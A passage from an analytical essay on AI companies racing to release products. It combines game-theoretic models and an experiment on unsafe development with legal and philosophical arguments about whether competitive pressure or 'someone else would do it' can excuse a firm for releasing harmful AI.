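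Suppose each firm values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. A firm would then refuse a 10% chance of catastrophe even if it were otherwise certain to win. Suppose also that the contest is close, so that making a product 1% stronger raises a firm's chance of beating one equal rival from 50% to 57%. By Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe is then 42%. If a firm needed a 10% stronger product to gain the same advantage, the chance would be about 7%. In both cases, every firm would be better off if all had stayed at the safe level. But a firm that tightens its restrictions alone gives up most of its chance of winning and still faces the same catastrophe.

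These two models differ on whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. The table shows the formulas applied to the 50% and 42% examples above.

| Number of competitors | Chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues | Chance of disaster, Polborn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 21% |

The two models measure different things, so only the direction of change matters here. In the first, a team with nine rivals rarely wins, so it rarely has to worry about the danger of its own AI. In the second, a firm that causes a catastrophe suffers the full harm however many others suffer too, while a slightly stronger product makes less difference against nine rivals than against one. Even Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only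 weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

A year later Polborn and two colleagues from the University of Chicago reached the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, and the danger rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

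Polborn co-wrote the papers behind both results, so economists have not established that having fewer AI companies would be safer. The effect on safety depends on what an additional firm changes. The later model also implies that rationing computing power could reduce safety when there are few firms, because they would have spent some of the withheld resources on safety.

### Would a firm release a product before testing it?

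The logic of a race to build the first superhuman AI can also apply to a more familiar race, the race to launch a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch a product now, or test it for a period and launch later. If only one firm launches now, it keeps the larger share of the market afterwards.

Suppose two firms compete in a market worth $1 billion in each of two periods if the product is safe. Their products share a design that has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, which would cost $4.5 billion in damages. One period of testing would certainly reveal the flaw. A firm that launches alone in the first period keeps 80% of the market in the second. If the firms launch together, they split the sales and the damages.

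If both firms test first, each expects to earn $400 million. If only one tests, it expects $160 million and the firm that launches immediately expects $540 million. If both launch immediately, each expects $350 million. Launching immediately therefore earns each firm more whatever the other does, so both launch without testing, as both companies went fast in the opening game. A firm with no competitor would test, because it would expect $800 million from testing first and $700 million from launching immediately.

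Choi and colleagues find that this kind of race is more likely when the firms' products share the same flaws. If one firm's product turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too, so the head start is worth more. This is a concern for AI, where many products depend on a few similar models.

They also find that competition can make firms too slow. If the products share flaws and private tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to launch and discover the problems at its own expense. Neither may launch, even when both would earn more by doing so. A firm that complains about competitive pressure should be able to explain why it expected to gain more from launching first than from waiting for another firm to launch.

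In Choi and colleagues' analysis, a firm deciding when to launch ignores part of the harm to society, but also part of the benefit to its customers. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, a firm without rivals will launch at the right time if it is liable for half the harm, and will be too cautious if it is liable for all of it. This rule doesn't end a race, because a firm that pays the right damages can still gain by launching before its rival. Choi and colleagues therefore think that direct regulation, along the lines of the European Union's AI Act, may be needed as well.

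### How much of the danger comes from rivalry?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of rivalry from that of moral hazard. Gan considers three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up. Each company wants to arrive first and counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds for all three.

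In the main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. Removing the contest for first place, while still letting each company ignore the danger to the others, closes more than 90% of this gap. The contest's share is smaller if the companies are first made to account for that danger, because ignoring it makes the contest fiercer. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. In a milder scenario, where racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, it accounts for 44%.

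Gan doesn't present these numbers as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. The conclusion that rivalry matters a great deal therefore follows partly from these inputs. The useful finding is that ending the race would not end the moral hazard. The common rule doesn't solve it either, since it serves the three companies' interests and leaves out everyone else's losses.

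The model also helps in judging voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. Gan expects the audits might reduce the danger but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

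### What do people do in an experiment?

These models predict what firms would do if they calculated their best option, but real people may act out of kindness or fear, or miscalculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a game for money. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

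Each participant played a company in a technology race against another participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 if the other player chose Safe and 2 if they chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

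The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group.

In a nine-round race in the 90% group, a player gains by being slightly less careful than the opponent, but both earn far less if they keep trying to do this. If both always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one chooses Unsafe just once while the other always chooses Safe, the player who chose Unsafe wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, for expected earnings of about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points.

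Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the 90% group was not more careful. They also predicted that people's taste for risky gambles, measured before the race, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but they found no significant link. The 10% group, which they added later, was less careful than the others, but the difference was modest and only just statistically significant in the main sample.

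Fernández Domingos and Han's remaining findings are more tentative because they came from a later search for other patterns. The clearest pattern was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the regression they had planned beforehand, which allowed for differences between pairs of players, this link was weaker and fell slightly short of statistical significance. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

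The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, however, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again in the estimates. A company that cites this experiment to show that it had to catch up is therefore relying on the experiment's weakest result.

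A more basic limit is that every player had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe alone, when it would still have paid more in every round. It also involved no moral hazard, because the setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. A company that skips a test also risks other people's safety, which could make its managers more or less careful than the players. Managers also have lawyers, colleagues and a reputation to think about, while the players were anonymous strangers competing for a few pounds.

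The experiment had two players per race, so it can't settle the disagreement about how the number of competitors affects risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a version of it with up to five players and found no consistent effect from adding competitors. But models that could recall the rules sometimes miscalculated the payoffs, so the result is poor evidence about companies.

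### Does the market ever reward caution?

Competition can make products safer when buyers want safety and can recognise it. A hospital choosing between two AI notetakers can try both for a month and have doctors check the notes. If one invents a detail in one of every hundred notes and the other in one of every thousand, the doctors will soon notice, and the hospital will reward the more careful developer with the contract.

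The argument that the market rewards safety is much weaker for harms that are rare or fall on other people. A month's trial won't reveal a one-in-a-million chance that the model helps somebody make a weapon. And someone who buys an image generator to make fake pictures of a neighbour may prefer the one with fewer safeguards. Askell and colleagues' case for market rewards is mostly theoretical. They cite research suggesting that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is complicated, and they offer no sales data showing that AI buyers pay more for safety. But they point out that staff at technology companies have objected to harmful uses of their work, which matters in an industry that competes hard for talent.

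Fear of a disaster could also restrain companies. Suppose that in the opening game, going fast creates a danger that lowers each company's expected payoff by 3, whether one of them goes fast or both do. Two careful companies still earn 6 each. A company that goes fast against a careful rival now earns 5, so it would rather be careful too. But if its rival goes fast, it loses 2 by being careful and breaks even by going fast. Each company will be careful if it trusts the other to be, so inspections or a believable promise might be enough to keep both careful, without any fine.

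*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the only equilibrium among the two kinds the paper studies has the firms hold back to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

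However, firms gain from holding back together only if the risk of disaster is high. Suppose that racing raises both firms' profits by 30% a year, and that slowing to the pace of safety research would halve this growth. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms do better by holding back together only if racing carries a risk of disaster of about 15% a year or more. Hardly anyone outside the two firms would accept a risk near that high. The firms tolerate it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

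The experiment offers a little evidence that fear of a setback makes players more cautious. They chose Unsafe about eight percentage points less often when the maximum risk of a setback was 60% instead of 10%, but raising it to 90% made no further difference. Fudenberg and Koh also report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. We would expect such statements from executives who want a slower race as long as everyone else slows down too, and they don't show whether any company has actually slowed down.

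### What do the models assume about the firm?

All these models assume that firms have a choice. In the opening game, a careful company facing a fast one earns 1 instead of 3. That is a good reason to be tempted to go fast, but the game doesn't show that the company couldn't survive on 1. In an equilibrium, no firm would gain by changing course alone, but a firm may still be able to do so. Most of the models also assume that firms care only about their own payoffs. Askell and colleagues adopt this assumption as a worst case they don't find plausible, and warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

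Some of the pressure to take risks comes from the firm's own attitude to losing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that hated losing ran a 50% risk of disaster, while two that minded half as much ran none, with the same technology and the same number of rivals. If a company's leaders think a competitor getting there first would be a calamity, that belief creates part of the pressure they face. They may be right about the competitor, but they would need to show it.

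Polborn's model makes it harder to blame competition for firms' risk-taking. All the firms end up equally reckless, but the level depends only on the firm that most wants to win. The others can truthfully say that they were matching a rival and would otherwise have taken less risk. The firm that most wants to win can't truthfully say this, but it has every reason to make the same claim, and its conduct looks the same from outside.

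## Can competitive pressure excuse a firm as a threat can excuse a person?

If a robber holds a gun to a bank clerk's head and orders her to open the safe, nobody blames her for handing over other people's money. An AI company that says its rivals left it no choice is asking for similar treatment. Philosophers and judges have long argued about when a threat excuses the person who gives in to it, and the conditions they have proposed help show how far the company's position resembles the clerk's.

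### When does a threat excuse a person?

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (online as Standard Ebooks' *The Will*), Aristotle discusses throwing a ship's cargo overboard in a storm. No captain would do this for its own sake, but any sensible one would do it to save the crew. Aristotle calls such acts "mixed" but closer to voluntary, because the captain could have kept the cargo. He considers an act fully compelled only when the person contributes nothing to it, as when a whirlwind carries a man off.

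The captain's choice is therefore open to judgement. Aristotle thought that people deserve praise for enduring something disgraceful for a great end, and blame for enduring it for a trivial one. Sometimes they deserve pardon because the pressure was more than human nature could bear. He also thought there were a few acts that no pressure could excuse, and found it absurd that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claimed that circumstances had compelled him to kill his mother.

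Aristotle also rejected the idea that attractive things can compel us. If they could, every act would be compulsory, since everybody acts to get something pleasant or noble. He would have been unlikely to excuse a firm that rushed out a dangerous product to win customers, though a firm trying to avoid ruin has a better case.

In 1884, English judges considered whether the threat of starvation could excuse killing. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens had escaped from a yacht in an open boat with another man and a cabin boy, Richard Parker. According to E-Law Resources' *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the group had gone seven days without food and five without water when Dudley and Stephens killed the boy, who was already close to death. The three men ate him, and rescuers reached them four days later. According to the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found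 that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, but the court still held that Dudley and Stephens had committed murder.

Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and objected that the men's defence left the decision to the person who would benefit from it. He conceded that the judges might have yielded to the same temptation, but he refused to change the rule for that reason. The court sentenced the men to death, but the Crown spared them and they served six months in prison. Their suffering reduced their punishment but did not make the killing lawful.

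The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which influenced the criminal codes of more than thirty American states, distinguishes duress from choice of evils. Duress excuses people who commit an offence because of unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. People lose this defence if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where such threats were probable. Choice of evils justifies an offence that a person believes is necessary to avoid a greater harm. Even when this defence succeeds, victims keep any right they had to sue.

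Read literally, the duress rule can't help an AI company, because a rival that launches a better chatbot isn't threatening anyone with unlawful force. *Excuse*, an encyclopedia article on the defence, uses two cases to show that the source of a threat matters. If an escaping prisoner will kill a driver unless he runs over a drunk man, the driver can plead duress, but he generally can't if he runs over the man to avoid plunging into an abyss. One possible reason is that the prisoner can still be punished. Competition is more like the abyss, since the rivals may have done nothing wrong.

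But blame doesn't have to follow the exact limits of criminal law, and a fairer approach is to ask whether the pressure on the firm had the features that make threats excusable. There are four main ones:

- The threat was grave enough that a reasonably firm person would have given in.
- There was no reasonable alternative. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Duress* (2017), an instruction for juries, a defendant who had a reasonable opportunity to escape has no defence.
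- The harm done was in proportion to the harm avoided.
- The person was not at fault for being in that position.

Proportion matters more for a justification than for an excuse. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress*, which contains the state's rule and a commentary, explains that criminal law shouldn't condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. Hawaii's earlier law required the threatened danger to be greater than the harm inflicted, but the current law doesn't. Someone in Hawaii who does more harm than she avoids may therefore have an excuse, even though she did the wrong thing.

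Courts take the condition about fault seriously. LexPlug's *Williams v. State* summarises an American case in which a man got involved with a drug organisation to repay a debt and later claimed that other criminals had coerced him. The court rejected the defence because his involvement had made such threats probable.

In Hawaii the defendant has to prove duress, while in Massachusetts the prosecution has to disprove it once there is some evidence of it. Hawaii's rule fits the earlier argument that a firm should have to prove its excuse from its own documents.

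### Would any of three firms pass?

Suppose three AI companies have each built a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Each company finds in testing that its chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses, and a fix would take three months. If a company launches now, its chatbot will seriously injure about 200 people before the fix is ready. These numbers and those below are invented.

The rich firm would lose some market share and $400 million in profit by waiting. The failing firm has enough cash for six weeks, so if it waits, it will close and 400 people will lose their jobs. The worried firm believes that if it waits, a careless rival may take over the market with a chatbot that would injure 1,000 people.

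| | Rich firm | Failing firm | Worried firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave threat? | No | Perhaps | Yes, if its evidence is good |
| No reasonable alternative? | No | Depends on what it tried | Depends on whom it warned |
| Harm in proportion? | No | No | Only if launching stops the rival often enough |
| No fault in getting there? | Usually | Depends on its earlier bets | Doubtful if it sped up the race |
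| Result | No excuse | Partial excuse at best | Possible justification, or an excuse for an honest mistake |

The rich firm has the weakest case. It would survive losing $400 million, and managers of reasonable firmness put up with bad years. It could also sell the chatbot only to hospitals for three months, where pharmacists would catch most of the wrong doses. The lost profit hardly counts in judging proportionality, because much of it would go to a rival's shareholders instead. The firm may be blameless for having competitors, but so is nearly every company, and that alone excuses nothing.

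The failing firm faces a more serious threat, but bankruptcy isn't much like a gun to the head, since limited liability normally protects the founder's savings. Still, a founder who has worked on the chatbot for ten years and has to face 400 colleagues is under pressure that many decent people would give in to. If the founder approached buyers, lenders and hospitals and none was interested, the only alternative to releasing the chatbot was to close the firm.

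Closing was still the right choice, because 400 lost jobs don't outweigh 200 serious injuries to people outside the company. Lord Coleridge quoted Lord Hale's older view that a man ordered by an attacker to kill an innocent person "ought rather to die himself". A company has even less reason to save itself by harming an innocent person, since nobody dies when it closes.

If the failing firm had looked hard for another way out, and had not got into trouble by gambling, it would have a partial excuse. People should think less badly of its founder than of the rich firm's managers, just as the Crown did not treat Dudley and Stephens like ordinary murderers. The patients would still have as strong a claim to compensation, although there might be no money to pay it. A founder who had borrowed heavily on a promise to be first to market would have a weaker excuse, for the same reason Williams did.

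It is also doubtful that a company can claim the excuse at all. The law makes allowances for duress because terror and pain can overwhelm people, and Lord Coleridge wrote of sufferings that might break "the strongest man". A company usually decides on a launch over several weeks, in meetings, with lawyers present. Its managers may have been frightened or exhausted, which could reduce their personal blame, but it is harder to see why this should reduce the company's.

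The worried firm has the most interesting case, and the closest to the argument in Anthropic's policy. It fears harm to other people, so it offers a justification, like the captain who sacrifices the cargo to save the crew. Whether the justification works depends partly on the expected number of injuries. If the rival has a 70% chance of winning the market when the firm waits, 700 people will be injured on average. If launching now cut that chance to 40%, the average would fall to 600, including 200 injuries from the firm's own product. But if it cut the chance only to 60%, the average would rise to 800. The firm therefore has to show that its launch would greatly reduce the rival's chance of winning, not merely that the rival is careless.

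Even if releasing the product would prevent more harm than it causes, the firm would be injuring some people to protect others. Dudley and Stephens could say that one death had saved three lives, but the court refused to compare the value of lives. That refusal is too strict a standard for a product launch, since nobody at the firm wants to injure a patient, and we accept medicines that harm a few people and help many more. But patients can read about a medicine's side effects before they take it, so the worried firm would have a much better case if it told its users about the dosing fault.

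The firm also has other options, such as showing regulators its evidence about the rival, publishing a warning or offering the rival its fix. It may not have time for these steps if the rival is launching next week, but it has plenty if it fears a rival's superhuman AI several years from now.

Lord Coleridge's question about who should be the judge is hardest for this firm to answer, because the company that decides a rival is too dangerous also gets the rival's customers. Sincerity is not enough either, since under the *Model Penal Code* a person who was reckless or negligent in judging an act necessary can still be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI later grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Two companies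 that each believe the other is more dangerous cannot both be right, so AI companies have good reason to be careful in making this judgment.

If the worried firm checked its evidence carefully and was still wrong, its excuse would be much like that of the nurse with the mislabelled vial. But its position also differs from the captain's, because an early launch gives rivals a reason to hurry, whereas throwing cargo overboard doesn't make the storm worse. A company that joined the race to keep AI out of worse hands is a little like a firefighter, who isn't reckless for choosing to enter burning buildings. But a firefighter doesn't make the fire worse, and if the company knew that its own launches would speed everyone up, it is partly at fault for the emergency it gives as its excuse.

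### Do the rules of business allow it?

A firm might reply that it doesn't need an excuse, because business has its own rules. Carr (1968) compared business to poker in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* He thought that ordinary business practice often breaks everyday moral rules, that most business people accept this, and that a firm that refused to join in would be at a serious disadvantage. In his view, a firm played fairly as long as it kept to the letter of the law.

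Unlike poker players, who have agreed to let others bluff them, customers mostly haven't agreed to be deceived. The philosopher Joseph Heath cites Arthur Applbaum's example of a used-car buyer who may fully expect the dealer to lie about the car's defects. That expectation doesn't give the dealer the right to lie. People outside the sale, such as a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake intimate picture, haven't agreed to take part at all.

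*Of Dice and Men*, a later reply to Carr, makes two further criticisms. The first is that Carr treated poker as if it represented games in general, although only some games involve bluffing. The second is that he confused one player's view of how to win with a view of business as a whole, which the public needs in order to decide whether the game is worth allowing and on what terms.

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that executives work for a company's owners and should usually make as much money for them as possible, while following the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". He thought an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is spending other people's money, which amounts to taxing them without an election. He also doubted that such spending would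 last, because shareholders could dismiss the executive, and customers and staff could leave for less scrupulous companies. By this reasoning, a manager should pay for three more months of testing only if the tests are profitable or the rules require them, and voters who want more testing should change the law.

This is a serious argument for leaving safety standards to governments, but Friedman based it on an ideal market in which nobody can coerce anyone else and people take part only if they benefit. Bystanders can't opt out of an AI accident. If executives impose a tax when they spend shareholders' money on the public, they also impose one when they put the public at risk to enrich shareholders, and nobody voted for either tax. Friedman accepted that some problems need political decisions, so he would probably have told bystanders to turn to their elected representatives, but people could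 be injured before the law changes.

Friedman's rules also forbid "deception or fraud", which includes hiding a dosing fault from customers. If ethical custom forbids knowingly poisoning people, Friedman and the firm's critics may agree about all three launches.

Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, starts by asking why we allow competition at all. Two petrol stations that keep undercutting each other would both earn more if they stopped, so they are in the same trap as the two companies in the opening game of the previous section. Governments forbid them to escape it by agreeing on prices, because lower prices benefit everyone else. Competition therefore releases firms from some everyday moral duties. A petrol station owner doesn't have to consider how a rival will feel about a price cut. But Heath thinks this freedom covers only the ways of competing that produce the wider benefits.

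His best example is Hungarian paprika. In 1994, after the country had privatised its food production, doctors traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to manufacturers who ground old paint into the spice to improve its colour. Honest producers were at a disadvantage, so the practice spread until officials had to order all paprika off the shelves. Producers faced the same pressure to copy their rivals as in a price war, but here the result harmed customers.

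Heath would let an AI company bargain hard, cut prices and take a rival's customers, but not profit by deceiving people or passing its costs to outsiders, even if the law allowed this and its rivals did it. He adds that firms shouldn't oppose regulations meant to correct such market failures.

Heath is more sympathetic to competitive pressure than this may suggest. He observes that a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations gives other surgeons no reason to do the same, but an athlete who takes steroids makes it hard for the others to stay clean. He thinks this kind of pressure may excuse a firm that copies a rival's misconduct, but can never justify the misconduct. His view fits the failing firm well, but it is less decisive against the worried firm, which claims to be preventing a greater harm and isn't asking for permission to behave as badly as its rival.

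Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even when markets work perfectly. Suppose an adult knows that a companion chatbot will keep her awake every night and pays for it anyway. Nobody has deceived her and no outsider is harmed, so it is hard to find a market failure, yet the company profits from harm to her. Endörfer and Larue also argue that in real markets the approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough. An AI company that took Heath's rule literally might have to close, because almost any widely used model will harm outsiders in some way.

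Heath admits that competition would probably prevent any company from meeting all his demands in the near term. According to a review of his later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the duties he sets out there include minimising harm to outsiders. This is more realistic but leaves open how much is enough. These problems matter most in borderline cases. When a company knows its chatbot will recommend dangerous doses, Heath's distinction between beating a rival and shifting harm onto someone else gives a clear answer.

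### What did the people in charge know?

Ignorance can excuse people too. Aristotle thought that someone who didn't know a particular fact, such as whom an act would affect or what it would cause, deserved pardon if they were sorry afterwards. But he didn't extend this to ignorance that was the person's own fault, and he noted that the penalty for an offence doubled if the offender was drunk. A company that skips a test can't fairly plead ignorance of what the test would have shown.

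Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, blames flaws in a flight control system that managers knew about and downplayed. It attributes the corner-cutting to pressure to sell high-performance products sooner and more cheaply than rivals. If that account is right, Boeing was like the rich firm. Its managers knew about a specific fault, and it was one of the largest companies in its industry, so it is hard to believe it had no alternative.

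Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the leaders of AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He thinks AI companies are doing something worse when they release ever more powerful models, and points out that the driver at least asks the passengers first.

Häggström rejects the possibility that the leaders don't know about the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Häggström also notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report in which it judged the model "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own,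 and called for further research.

Häggström suggests other explanations for their conduct. They may think that someone else would build the technology anyway, or that it is important for their own company to get there first. They may also be overconfident or responding to commercial incentives. He thinks all of these play a part, but warns that an explanation "is not automatically an excuse". In his view, a company that acts on its commercial incentives and tells itself that others would do the same is like a player who always chooses the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma.

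Häggström is right about commercial incentives, the rich firm's excuse, but his argument is less complete for the worried firm, whose leaders believe they must beat a more dangerous company. That belief might justify their conduct as well as explain it. He mentions it mainly to explain how the companies came about, and doesn't investigate whether it was ever true. He also puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute, though he argues that the companies should have to prove it is small.

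The open letter is also limited as evidence of what a company knew. An executive who signed it knew about a general danger, but may have had no idea that a particular chatbot would recommend the wrong dose of a heart drug. For ordinary harms, complaints and test results are much better evidence. Blame should also depend on what people knew, whether or not they said it in public. Blaming the signers more than competitors who had read the same research and kept quiet would reward silence.

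The rich firm and the failing firm are more to blame if they understood the danger, but the worried firm has no case unless it understood it. It can't claim both that it hurried because AI was so dangerous and that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

If a firm really feels trapped by competition, we should expect it to look for a way out, just as a bank clerk who opened the safe at gunpoint will call the police as soon as the robber has gone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their website that a company which thinks it has no choice but to race "should be begging world leaders" to stop the race. Amodei's call in September for a slower pace is at least a step in this direction. If a company blames its rivals while lobbying against rules that would bind every firm, that is good evidence that it didn't feel forced, unless it can show that the proposed rules were bad.

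## If another firm would release it anyway, does holding back matter?

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will continue without George, and that the post would go to another chemist who has no scruples and would probably speed up the research.

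In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who objects to taking a job in weapons research. An older chemist tells him that if he refuses, someone else will take the job and pursue the research with more zeal. AI companies that point to their rivals are making the same argument, which claims both that somebody else will do the job and that somebody else will do it worse. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, calls these claims "No Difference" and "Self-Defeat", and warns that people easily confuse them. He thinks the first may be true but justifies little, while the second would justify a great deal but isn't true. He was writing about lawyers, politicians and business executives, so his view of the facts doesn't settle the matter for AI.

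The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He pointed out that if the excuse works for a weapons scientist, it works for almost anyone, because there is always somebody willing to become a hired killer or a torturer. Few people would take it seriously from a torturer, but Glover thought it was very hard to refute, especially for those who judge acts mainly by their consequences.

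### How much harm does holding back prevent?

Suppose a company has finished an image generator that some customers will use to make fake intimate pictures. Once released, it will do 5 units of harm a month until a new filter, due in 20 months, blocks such pictures everywhere, so releasing it today would do 100 units of harm. There is a 90% chance that a rival will release the same product in four months, and a 10% chance that nobody will. These numbers are invented.

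If the company holds back and the rival goes ahead, the harm lasts 16 months instead of 20, so holding back prevents 20 of the 100 units of harm. If no rival goes ahead, it prevents all 100. With a 90% chance that the rival goes ahead, holding back prevents 28 units on average (10% of 100 plus 90% of 20). The company would be right nine times out of ten to say "they would have done it anyway," but it could still expect to prevent more than a quarter of the harm by holding back.

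This assumes that a second seller adds no harm, because the same people would make the same pictures with either product. If *p* is the chance that the rival releases its product and *d* is the rival's delay in months, holding back prevents *100(1 − p) + 5dp* units of harm. The table shows how this amount changes.

| Chance that the rival releases | 1 month later | 4 months later | 10 months later |
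|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5 | 60 | 75 |
| 90% | 14.5 | 28 | 55 |
| 100% | 5 | 20 | 50 |

Companies that use this argument usually talk about how likely a rival is to release, but how long the rival would take can matter more. If the rival's release is certain instead of 90% likely, the harm prevented falls from 28 units to 20. If the likelihood stays at 90% but the rival's delay is one month instead of four, it falls from 28 to 14.5. Holding back prevents no harm only if the rival is certain to release on the same day.

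The philosopher Richard Chappell defends the argument in that extreme case in his blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He imagines that everyone else is certain to bring about some collective harm whatever one person does. He thinks that person has no reason to make futile attempts at cooperation, and that the fault lies with the others. If a company knew that another firm would release an identical product on the same day, its own release would add no harm. But companies seldom know this, and if a rival were certain to release the product four months later, the company could still prevent 20 units of harm by holding back.

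Holding back delays the product's benefits along with its harms, so the rival doesn't change the balance between them. If the product does 60 units of good and 100 of harm, releasing it leaves the world 40 units worse off, and holding back prevents 28% of that loss, or about 11 units. A release that would be wrong without a rival doesn't become right because a rival would sell the same thing. The rival mainly changes who earns the profit, which matters much more to the company than to everyone else.

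Even when a firm has a much smaller chance of preventing a harm by holding back, that chance multiplied by the size of the harm can still give it a reason to do so. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considers a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so only one purchase in 25 triggers a new order. Because that order is for 25 birds, each purchase leads on average to one more bird being raised and killed.

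The philosopher Julia Nefsky is sceptical of such calculations. According to Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she draws on the idea that supply chains have buffers, so a shopper may have good reason to think the threshold is far away and the chance of crossing it is well below the average. An AI company could have a similar buffer if twenty rivals already sold the same image generator. Her argument is much less help to a company that would be the first to sell the product.

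Some harms from AI are spread so thinly that no victim could notice one company's part in them. Glover used a story to examine this kind of problem. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. They return a week later with troubled consciences, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit has now taken enough from anyone for the victim to notice, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

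*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes on Glover from Pomona College, quotes a student who doubted that this argument proves enough, because one driver's share of the smog in Los Angeles is too small to show that the driver did anything wrong. The objection is fair for drivers, but it is weaker for a company that supplies a tenth of the tools people use to flood the web with fake reviews, because a tenth of the harm is not a small amount.

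Both of the company's estimates so far are for a rival with the same product. If the rival's version is more harmful, the company can make the "Self-Defeat" argument (B3 in the case for the firm). Suppose the rival's version would do 7 units of harm a month instead of 5. If an early release would shut the rival out completely, releasing leads to 100 units of harm and holding back to an expected 100.8, so the company has a very slight case for releasing. If the rival would enter anyway and take half the customers, releasing leads to about 114 units and holding back to about 101. The rival's version would then have to do nearly 9 units a month before releasing was the better choice.

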